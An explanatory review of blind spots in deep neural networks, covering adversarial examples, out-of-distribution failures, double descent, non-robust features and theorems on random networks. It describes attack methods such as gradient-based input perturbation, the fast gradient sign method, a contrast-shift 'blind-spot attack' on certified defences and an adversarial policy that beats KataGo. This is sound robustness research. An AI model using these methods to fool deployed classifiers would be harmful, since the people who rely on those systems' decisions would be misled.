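# Blind spots in deep neural networks: how model size, training and software relate to adversarial and out-of-distribution failures

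## What a blind spot is and why capacity was suspected

A blind spot of a deep neural network is a region of possible inputs where the network fails systematically, often with high confidence, although it does well on ordinary tests. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the phrase in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs by amounts too small for a person to notice and got wrong answers from good image classifiers. They suspected that the great expressiveness of deep networks contributed to these errors. The failures persist in 2026, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

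### Training, testing and what a test misses

A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that takes an input such as an image and returns a probability for each possible label. Training starts from random parameters. A program runs labelled examples through the network and computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label: about 0.1 when that probability is 90 per cent, about 4.6 when it is 1 per cent. The program then works out the gradient, meaning the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter a small step the other way:

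θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(θ; x, y)

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for the input, y for its label, L for the loss and η for the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step many thousands of times. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into updates. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) applies the rule above to small random batches of examples, while Adam also rescales the step for each parameter separately.

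Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. Those examples usually come from the same collection as the training data, so test accuracy estimates only average performance on that source of inputs. If a blind spot affects one natural image in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 images has about a 10 per cent chance of containing any such image, and one extra error among 10,000 would not be noticeable.

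Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalises well could be so easy to fool. Perhaps, they suggested, the bad inputs have extremely low probability and yet lie close to virtually every test image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. They offered this only as a possibility and admitted that they did not know how often such inputs occur. (The comparison is loose. If a network's output varies continuously, any input that it gets wrong by a clear lead has a small ball of wrong answers around it, so the bad set is not mere dust.)

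### Adversarial and out-of-distribution failures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually very slightly, so that the network gets it wrong. Researchers limit the attacker to a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed under a stated norm. The ℓ2 norm measures the straight-line length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget.

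The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point where the network's answer changes. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, so a small constant means the output changes slowly. If the winning label leads by a score of g, and that lead has Lipschitz constant K, then the margin is at least g/K, and no smaller change to the input can overturn the answer.

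An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source or set of conditions than the training data, such as another camera, another hospital or snowy weather, and can occur without an attacker. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that benchmark data are often a cleaned and normalised subset of natural inputs, which leaves out many inputs that people can label easily. A common cause of failure is a spurious correlation, in which a feature predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use. If nearly all the training photographs of cows show grass, a network can score well by detecting grass and then fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Such failures barely affect average accuracy when cows on beaches are rare, so researchers also report worst-group error, the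 error rate on the subgroup where the model does worst. People who audit models use "blindspot" in roughly this sense, to mean a group of similar images that a model gets wrong, as in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022).

Within either family, a network can err by changing its answer when nothing relevant has changed, which is the over-sensitivity that Szegedy and colleagues found, or by keeping its answer when the right answer has changed. Tramèr and colleagues showed the second error by altering 20 pixels to turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, which excessively invariant models still classified as a 3. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, altered a photograph of a goose step by step until any person would call it a Scottish terrier, but a standard classifier still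 answered "goose" with very high confidence.

Fixing the first fault can cause the second. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defended network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep giving the original, correct label for 87 per cent of test digits, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they altered digits by hand within that limit, the network agreed with human labellers on only 12 per cent of the results. The guarantee still held, but the changes had turned the images into different digits. A claim that larger networks are "more robust" therefore means little unless the reader knows which fault the experimenters measured.

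### Capacity, interpolation and double descent

Capacity is the range of functions a network can represent. Researchers often approximate it by the number of parameters. A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example, and it interpolates when it fits every example exactly, including any that are mislabelled.

Polynomials show why high capacity was once suspected of causing blind spots. Take ten points on a smooth curve. A straight line has two coefficients and misses the bends. A polynomial of degree 9 has ten coefficients, and exactly one such polynomial passes through all ten points. This is the interpolation threshold, where the model is only just large enough to fit the data. Between the points, the fit can be very poor. For equally spaced points on a smooth function such as 1/(1 + 25x²), the polynomial swings widely near the ends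 of the interval, and the worst error grows without limit as the number of points and the degree rise together. Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation*, point out that this effect, the Runge phenomenon, occurs even without noise in the data. The result resembles a blind spot, with zero error at every known point and large errors in the gaps.

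If the degree rises to 30, infinitely many polynomials pass through the ten points, and the result depends on the rule used to pick one. A common rule is to pick the minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Under a suitable rule, the error on new data falls again. This pattern, in which the error falls, rises to a peak near the threshold and falls again, is called double descent. In a polynomial example with 20 data points, *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) puts the peak at about 20 parameters.

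The second descent does not always occur, even here. Wein and Wojtowytsch built polynomials from Chebyshev polynomials, a standard set of wave-like functions, and took the minimum-norm fit. As the degree grew, the fit approached zero almost everywhere, which is typically worse than a flat line at the average height. In a companion article, they penalised higher-degree Chebyshev polynomials more heavily, and proper double descent appeared. Wilson (2025) uses similar examples in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* to argue that flexibility does no harm when combined with a preference for simple fits. In one example, a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that rises with degree describes simple data sensibly, although the same model can fit pure noise.

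In neural networks, that preference can come from training itself. Implicit bias is an optimiser's tendency to reach one particular solution among the many that fit the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the known mathematics for linear models, where gradient descent started near zero reaches the minimum-norm solution. It also cautions that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better.

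Double descent also concerns only average error, which can miss blind spots. In the Chebyshev example, the polynomial approaches zero on average but still has to pass through all ten points, so it must form a narrow spike at each point whose value is not zero. A function can therefore have a small average and still be extremely steep right next to the training data, where adversarial examples occur.

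Parameter counts are also a crude measure of capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) trained transformers, the networks behind current language models, on random strings with no patterns to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits of storage per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for a family of much smaller transformers, so the figure depends a good deal on the set-up. At either rate, the largest language models are not overparameterised in the polynomial sense. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens (word pieces) of training text. If their rate holds at that size, the model could store about one bit for every 500 tokens. The interpolation explanation fits image classifiers that make many passes over a small dataset far better than it fits these language models.

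### The capacity hypothesis and its rivals

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that expressiveness is the reason deep networks succeed, but that "it also causes them to learn uninterpretable solutions" with counter-intuitive properties. They pictured adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. Galloway and colleagues (2018) later blamed, more specifically, increasing capacity without regularisation while datasets stayed the same size. Regularisation is any pressure towards simpler fits, such as a penalty on large weights. If they are right, bigger networks trained on the same data should be more fragile, and more data or stronger regularisation should help.

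Some of the evidence against excess capacity as the cause was there from the start. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their altered images also fooled networks trained on separate data, and concluded that the examples were "not just the results of overfitting". If each failure were an accident of one network's excess capacity, we would expect different networks to fail on different images. A later theorem, the law of robustness, even suggests that networks may have too few parameters, because under its assumptions fitting noisy data smoothly takes far more parameters than merely fitting it.

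*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are fragile because they are too linear. A linear function adds up its inputs, so thousands of tiny changes, each in the harmful direction, produce a large total. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this explanation, finding that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses more bends in the network's function than a path in a random direction.

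Other suspects do not depend on size:

- Input dimension: Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, took the same images at rising resolutions and found adversarial examples steadily easier to construct.
- The data: Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that datasets contain features which really do predict the label but which a tiny change can flip, so a network that uses them is accurate and fragile at once.
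- The training algorithm: of all the functions that fit the data, training may settle on a fragile one, and *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (2019) puts part of the blame on the usual loss.

A newer possible explanation, superposition, also involves capacity. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and an attacker can disturb one through the others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents this as at least one cause and notes that no explanation is widely accepted. Several of the proposed explanations could easily be true together.

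### What a training library does

Hardly anyone writes gradient code by hand. A training library such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX records a network's operations and applies the chain rule backwards through them to compute the gradient. It also supplies optimisers, default settings and the numerical routines that run on the hardware.

The choice of optimiser could matter because different optimisers may reach different fits to the same data. Default starting weights, penalties and small constants in the update rule could matter because many users never change them. Numerical precision could matter too, since libraries let users store numbers in 16 or 32 bits. The nearest evidence comes from Morris and colleagues, who measured 3.51 bits of capacity per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit. This is a small gain for twice the storage, and they measured memorisation rather than robustness.

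The library also serves anyone who goes looking for failures. Hold the parameters fixed, differentiate with respect to the input instead, and climb:

x ← x + α ∇_x L(θ; x, y)

Here α is the step size, and after each step the attacker reduces any change that exceeds the budget. Balasubramanian and colleagues moved mostly at right angles to this gradient, so the model's confidence stayed steady while the image changed. Easy access to gradients can therefore reveal more blind spots without creating new ones.

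### What each kind of evidence can settle

A search can prove that a network has a failure, but finding none does not prove that the network has none. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) stress in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because someone may later find a stronger attack. A search also does not show how often users will encounter a failure, or whether a smaller network would have avoided it.

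Theorems about adversarial examples hold only when their assumptions do. Szegedy and colleagues observed that a small bound on a network's Lipschitz constant rules out adversarial examples, but a large bound does not prove that they exist. Many proofs that such examples are inevitable assume that each class of images spreads widely over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that in real data, classes instead occupy an exponentially smaller share of that space as resolution rises. Attacks still got easier, so the proofs cannot be the full explanation.

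Testing whether size causes blind spots requires varying size alone, which is hard. A wider network is often more accurate on ordinary inputs too, and may need different training settings. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features* raises the same problem with comparing neural networks to support vector machines, an older type of classifier, because the two differ in much besides nonlinearity and robustness.

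Audits find failures that matter to users, but only in the data the auditors have. Their counts of blind spots are also unreliable, because automatic methods tend to merge separate blind spots into one. Records of deployed systems give the most direct evidence of actual harm but the weakest evidence of its cause, because incident reports seldom include a test of the same case on a smaller network.

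## Searches inside trained networks: what the failure regions look like

### The 2013 experiment

Szegedy and colleagues treated the hunt for blind spots as an optimisation problem. They took an image x, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f give that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The last condition keeps all m pixel values between 0 and 1, the ends of the brightness scale. This problem is hard to solve directly, because a label either changes or stays the same and so offers no slope to follow. The loss does have a slope, so they minimised this instead, within the same pixel limits:

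c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

Here c sets how heavily the search penalises changes to the image. If c is large, the best solution leaves the image almost untouched. If c is small, the search can change the image freely until the classifier gives the wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues tried different values of c to find a small change that still flipped the label. For each value they ran L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates curvature from recent gradients.

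The method may miss the nearest adversarial example, so the distances it finds are only upper limits. It would find the nearest one if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false low points, but a deep network's loss is not convex.

Their most detailed results come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, so 0.06 means about 6 per cent of the range from black to white. The table gives the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. The parameter counts follow from the layer sizes. A 100-100-10 network has two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs.

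| Classifier | Parameters | Test error | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight penalty | 7,850 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, stronger penalty | 7,850 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, extreme penalty | 7,850 | 20% | 0.14 |
| 100-100-10 network | 89,610 | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| 200-200-10 network | 199,210 | 1.54% | 0.065 |

The larger network has 25 times as many parameters as the linear classifier and fits every training image, yet it took slightly more distortion to fool. If excess capacity were the main cause, we would expect it to take less. The comparison is rough because the linear classifier's loss is convex, so its measured distortion should be close to the true minimum, while the true minimums for the two networks could be lower than the table shows. A stronger weight penalty clearly increased the distortion needed, but it also greatly reduced accuracy.

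The choice of optimiser cannot explain these failures by itself either. Szegedy and colleagues trained the MNIST classifiers with L-BFGS, and found the same weakness in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained with SGD. AlexNet classified all the altered photographs in their examples as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. That is about a tenth of the 0.06 measured on MNIST digits, but it is spread over far more pixels. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the straight-line length of the distortion is about 2.5, against 1.7 for the digit. So the much larger network looks more fragile per pixel but less fragile by straight-line length, which makes comparisons across datasets a poor test of capacity.

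"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports upper limits on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product over the eight layers is about 790,000. Every extra layer with a limit above 1 raises this product, so depth could in principle make a network more sensitive. But the product assumes that every layer amplifies the same change as much as it can, which is unlikely in practice.

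### Transfer between networks

Random noise did far less damage than the search. Gaussian noise of 0.1, larger than the adversarial distortions, caused no errors in either network on the training images. In a separate experiment, it raised the test error of networks trained on half the data only from about 2 per cent to between 2.6 and 2.8 per cent.

Szegedy and colleagues then tested each classifier on images altered to fool the others. Images made for the 200-200-10 network fooled the 100-100-10 network 20.3 per cent of the time, and the rate in the other direction was 6.6 per cent. Some of the transfer figures are misleading without the error rate on unaltered images. The most heavily penalised linear classifier misclassified 21.1 per cent of the images made for the 100-100-10 network, but it also misclassified 21.2 per cent of unaltered images.

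In the more telling test, the researchers split the 60,000 training images in two and trained a 100-100-10 network on each half. When they altered test images to fool one network, the other misclassified 5.9 per cent of them, against 2.4 per cent for images with random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the alterations to 0.1 in the same directions, the error rose to 43 per cent, against 2.7 per cent for noise of that size.

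The smallest changes that fool one network mostly do not fool another, but their directions are partly shared. A change just large enough to cross one network's decision boundary often crosses another's if it is made somewhat larger in the same direction. These shared directions are evidence against the idea that failure regions are arbitrary pockets peculiar to each network. They do not rule out capacity as a cause, because extra capacity might help different networks learn the same fragile patterns.

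### Why random noise misses what gradients find

Take a linear score, s = w · x, with 784 weights that are each +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker may change each pixel by 0.1. If every change has the same sign as its weight, all the contributions add up:

784 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.784

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. Their sum averages zero and typically has a size of

√784 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.028

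Suppose the correct label leads by 0.5. The aligned change easily overturns that lead, and even 0.064 per pixel would be enough. With random signs, the total effect would have to land about 18 standard deviations from its average to do the same. That happens in fewer than one draw in 10⁶⁹, so adding random noise will almost certainly not reveal this failure.

A single gradient calculation finds the aligned perturbation, because the gradient of the score with respect to the input is w, whose entries give all 784 signs. The score change from an aligned perturbation grows in proportion to the number of inputs n, while the change from a random one grows with √n, so the ratio between them is √n. This ratio is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

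Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to develop the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. They also confirmed that training on randomly perturbed digits is a poor defence against such attacks. An undefended maxout network (one whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4 per cent of attacked digits. With noise added in training, the error rate was 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending on the type of noise.

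### Excessive linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues extended this arithmetic to real networks, whose designers choose units that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train.

Their best evidence is that very simple models fail as well. A linear classifier with 785 parameters told threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Changing each pixel by 0.25, which is visible but leaves the digits readable, raised the error rate to 99 per cent. A model can therefore fail in this way without excess capacity.

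They also followed the maxout network's scores as they moved an image further along the attack direction. The scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels stayed stable over a wide range, so the failures filled broad regions. Linearity could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If networks resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce, they should make similar mistakes. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both got an attacked digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. By the same measure, a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near a stored template, agreed with the maxout network 54.3 per cent of the time.

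That template-based network misclassified 55.4 per cent of the attacked digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2 per cent, compared with 97.6 per cent for the maxout network. Templates generalise poorly, however, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions of the network well.

On this view, greater capacity may help prevent these failures. A linear classifier cannot keep its output constant around every training image and still give different answers to different images, but a network with enough hidden units can. Goodfellow and colleagues widened their maxout network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. The network's error under their attack fell to 17.9 per cent. Because they made both changes together, the drop can't be attributed to size alone, and they tested only a one-step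 attack.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found bends in the network's function between an image and its adversarial version. This rules out the strict version of the linear account, which places both within one linear piece of the function. A looser version can still hold, because small changes can add up across many bends as long as the slope keeps roughly the same direction.

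In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the argument that high input dimension explains adversarial examples. They argued that adding pixels increases both the effect of the attack and the original score, so the ratio between the two need not change. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. The change per pixel needed to fool it stayed almost the same. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues later found, by contrast, that attacks get easier as resolution rises. One possible reason for the difference is that Tanay and Griffin tested only a linear classifier on smoothly enlarged digits.

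They also built a task with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. The linear classifier learned to ignore the noise. To change its answer, an attacker had to turn the black half white, which changes the true class. Linearity and many dimensions are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

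### Boundaries tilted by overfitting

Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes lies very close to the data. Real images hardly vary in some directions, and the boundary can tilt along those directions without changing the classification of ordinary images.

A two-dimensional example shows this. One class is at x₁ = 1 and the other at x₁ = −1, with x₂ = 0 for every data point. The boundary x₁ = 0 separates the classes, and each point is a distance of 1 from it. The boundary x₁ + 100x₂ = 0 classifies the data the same way, but each point is only about 0.01 from it. An attacker can then change the predicted class with a small change to x₂, which never varied in training.

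Tilting the boundary still has almost no effect on classification when the data have many dimensions and are slightly noisy. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variance of the data is a million times smaller in one direction than in another, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the answer for only 0.2 per cent of the data.

They showed that fitting noise can make a classifier tilt in this way. They returned to the half-black, half-white images and replaced 5 per cent of them with pure noise. A regularised support vector machine misclassified some of the noise images and tilted 3 per cent of a right angle from the safest direction, the line between the two class averages. An unregularised one with the same number of parameters fitted all the training images, but it tilted 97 per cent of a right angle and became vulnerable to changes that a person could barely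 see.

In a test on MNIST threes and sevens with seven strengths of regularisation, the tilt rose from about 5 to 92 per cent of a right angle as regularisation weakened. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength, so part of the tilt improved accuracy and the rest was overfitting.

Whitening the digits, a common data preparation step that rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, accidentally made the problem far worse. Rounding errors had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening amplified them. The resulting classifier had a test error of only 1.5 per cent, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ in pixel distance could fool it. Ordinary numerical software had helped create this blind spot, although a minimum threshold on the variance would have prevented it.

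This is the best support among the early searches for the view that overfitting causes blind spots. But it attributes them to weak regularisation, and all the experiments used linear models. Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of the same tilt, but did not test this. They also found that the usual penalty on large weights protects a classifier only when the classifier works directly on pixel values. A deep network classifies using features computed by its earlier layers, so the penalty may not protect it.

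### Predictive features that people do not use

A direction of low variation can also carry real information. Suppose two classes average +0.01 and −0.01 along some direction, with a standard deviation of 0.005 within each class. A classifier using only this direction would label 97.7 per cent of new examples correctly. Yet a change of 0.02 along it, perhaps invisible in the image, would turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other.

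Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image datasets are full of such patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

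It is robustly useful if this agreement survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not discourage a network from relying on such features.

Ilyas and colleagues' main experiment tested whether these features help on new images. They changed photographs very slightly so that a trained network misclassified them, then used the wrong answers as labels in a new training set. For example, they labelled a photograph of a dog "cat" if the network now classified it as a cat, so the whole set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new network scored 63.3 per cent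 when they had picked the false labels at random, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the small changes might also carry faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He found that these traces could account for only a small part of the accuracy. A stricter version of the experiment, by Ilyas and colleagues, largely rules out this explanation. They gave every image of one class the same false label, for instance labelling all dogs "cat". A network that relied on visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The network trained on these labels still scored 43.7 per cent.

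They also tried to remove the fragile features from the training images. Using a network that adversarial training had already made robust, they altered an unrelated image for each training image until the two produced nearly the same internal activations. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a network with good robust accuracy. When they made the images with a non-robust network instead, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Changing only the training data can therefore make a network more robust, but making that data requires a network that is already robust.

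This account also predicts when adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a single source network. The source network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

If they are right, capacity matters mainly because a model must detect a faint pattern to rely on it. A model too small to detect the pattern would avoid that weakness but lose some accuracy. Robustness does not always require this loss, however. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate, fragile one.

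Critics have mostly questioned how much the non-robust features account explains. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples designed not to transfer to other networks. A new network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images, so the examples contained no useful features and were faults of one particular classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and claim only that non-robust features are one cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling examples that do not directly exploit these features "adversarial bugs" and describing them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. The original suspicion about capacity remains most plausible for these bugs, since a flexible model has more ways to make errors that other models don't share. Nakkiran's result shows that bugs exist,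 but not whether larger networks have more of them.

Others have asked what these features are. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh showed that a robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one can satisfy the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues answered that a network trained only on such mixtures would not have generalised as theirs did. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges their usefulness more directly. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and concludes that they are not real features in this sense.

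*A Discussion of 'Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features'* collects six comments. In one, Gilmer and Hendrycks treat non-robust features as a special case of a wider weakness to changes in the data. The cow-on-grass problem also fits that description.

### Large changes that a network ignores

All these searches are for small input changes that have a large effect on the output. It is also possible to search for large changes that have no effect, and some of these must exist in any classifier. A digit classifier turns 784 pixel values into ten scores, so around almost any image, at least 774 independent directions leave all ten scores unchanged, to a first approximation. Adding parameters to the network does not alter this, because it follows from the number of inputs and outputs. The network fails when a change along one of these directions turns the image into a different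 digit but leaves the scores the same.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, made such failures visible with an invertible network, which can be run backwards from its output to an image. The network outputs class scores and many other values that don't affect its decision. They combined the class scores of one image with the other values from a second image and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the same class scores as the first. They attributed much of the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which trains a network to use enough evidence to predict the label but does little to make it use the rest.

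Balasubramanian and colleagues, who altered a photograph of a goose to look like a terrier without changing the classifier's answer, also studied the images between the two. The classifier stayed highly confident in that answer along the whole straight line from the original image to the altered one. The same was true for target images from many other classes, so the region resembles a star, with arms reaching from one photograph towards pictures of quite different things. This pattern appeared in both convolutional networks and transformers. These regions are much larger than the tiny pockets that Szegedy and colleagues imagined, though random sampling would be just as unlikely to hit one of the arms.

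### The blind-spot attack

Defences against small changes can leave gaps. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) suspected that adversarial training would give weak protection far from the training images. They used the internal features of adversarially trained networks to measure the distance from each test image to its five nearest training images. Attacks succeeded more often on the more distant images, most clearly on CIFAR-10.

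They then made new test images with a very simple formula:

x′ = αx + β

On a pixel scale from −0.5 to 0.5, a value of α slightly below 1 lowers the contrast, and β shifts the brightness. People and the network still classify the new images correctly, so the images are not adversarial examples, and the weakness shows only when someone attacks them.

On MNIST, the defended network classified 98.2 per cent of the original digits correctly, and a gradient-based attack with a budget of 0.3 per pixel fooled it on 9.7 per cent of those. With α = 0.7 and β = 0, accuracy was 98.4 per cent, but the attack succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time. Part of this rise occurred because a change of 0.3 is relatively larger in an image with less contrast. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the budget in proportion, to 0.21, the attack still succeeded 82.45 per cent of the time.

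Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, had the same problem. For one such network, cutting contrast by 10 per cent and shifting brightness slightly left accuracy almost unchanged at 97.4 per cent but raised attack success from 2.15 to 80.7 per cent, even with the reduced budget. The attack did not break any guarantee, because a certificate covers a particular image up to a particular distance, and the method had trained the network to be certifiable only on its training images.

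Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the attack's success is less well supported than the attack itself. They describe the altered images as lying in parts of the data that training had covered thinly, but in the feature space they used to measure distance, these images were barely further from the training data than the originals. That distance therefore cannot account for such a large loss of robustness. Part of the reason may be that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. A network can resist small changes by in effect rounding each pixel, and a grey background would disrupt the rounding. The experiment does show that a network can remain highly accurate on slightly changed images without remaining robust on them.

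### Losing positions in superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, an attacker can reach a blind spot only through legal moves, not by altering pixels. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was weak enough for human amateurs to beat.

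Its most effective method was to lead KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then surround it. KataGo did not recognise the danger until it could no longer save the group. A strong human player learned the method and beat KataGo without computer help, and the method also worked against other leading programs. Ordinary self-play had evidently produced such positions, or punished the mistake, too rarely for the program to learn from them.

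Attempts to fix the weakness have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the losing positions, training repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Some stopped the known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring-shaped group, so the extra training had taught the programs to handle particular versions of the attack without removing the underlying weakness.

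## Theory of network size: when large models must, and need not, be fragile

### Fragility before training

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks that behave almost linearly. Since 2020, a series of theorems has borne this out for networks with random weights, which have not yet learned anything. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of k units:

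f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ · x)

Each w_ℓ is a random weight vector of length about 1, each a_ℓ is randomly +1 or −1, and ψ is the activation function that every unit applies. The sign of f gives the predicted class. The input x is a vector of d numbers with length √d.

In a linear function, f(x) = w · x, random contributions mostly cancel, while the effects of a change aligned with w add up, as in the earlier example with 784 weights. If w has length 1 and a random direction, f(x) is typically about 1 in size, and a step slightly longer than 1 against w usually flips its sign. For an input with d values, that step is only about 1/√d of the input's length, which is 3.6 per cent for an MNIST digit and 0.26 per cent for a 224 × 224-pixel colour image.

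A random network is nearly linear close to x. Each hidden unit bends the function only along its own weight vector. In high dimensions, any given step is almost at right angles to most of these vectors, and the small bends that remain have random signs and largely cancel. Bubeck and colleagues showed that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the gradient has a length of about 1 and changes by only about 1/√d over a step of length 1. The gradient at x therefore accurately predicts the step's effect, and a single gradient step flips the sign of the output. The attack works even if the function is very complicated at distances comparable to √d, because the step is much shorter than that.

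For ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, a step along one fixed direction, Σ a_ℓ w_ℓ, works for almost any input. The attacker therefore does not need the gradient at x.

These proofs limit the number of units, k. With a smooth activation function, k can be constant or grow with d at any rate slower than exponential. With ReLU units, k must exceed d by a factor of about (log d)² and stay well below e^(d^0.24). The upper limits left open the possibility that extremely wide networks are more robust. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed these upper limits. Its proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the direction of the attack, and the result holds for almost any activation function and any width that grows with d.

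*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers. The narrowest layer can be far smaller than the widest, but its width must exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, and that power rises with depth. The change needed is again the input's length times a constant/√d, although the constant in the theorem grows exponentially with the number of layers.

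They also proved that some limit on depth is necessary. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network can compute an almost constant function. Small changes then don't flip its answer, but only because it gives nearly every input the same answer. How sensitivity changes between these two extremes is an open question.

On this evidence, ordinary architectures are fragile even before training. The size of the input change needed to fool them depends on the input dimension and hardly at all on width, so a very wide network is no easier to fool than a moderately wide one. Because random networks have not learned a task, these results leave open whether training removes the fragility.

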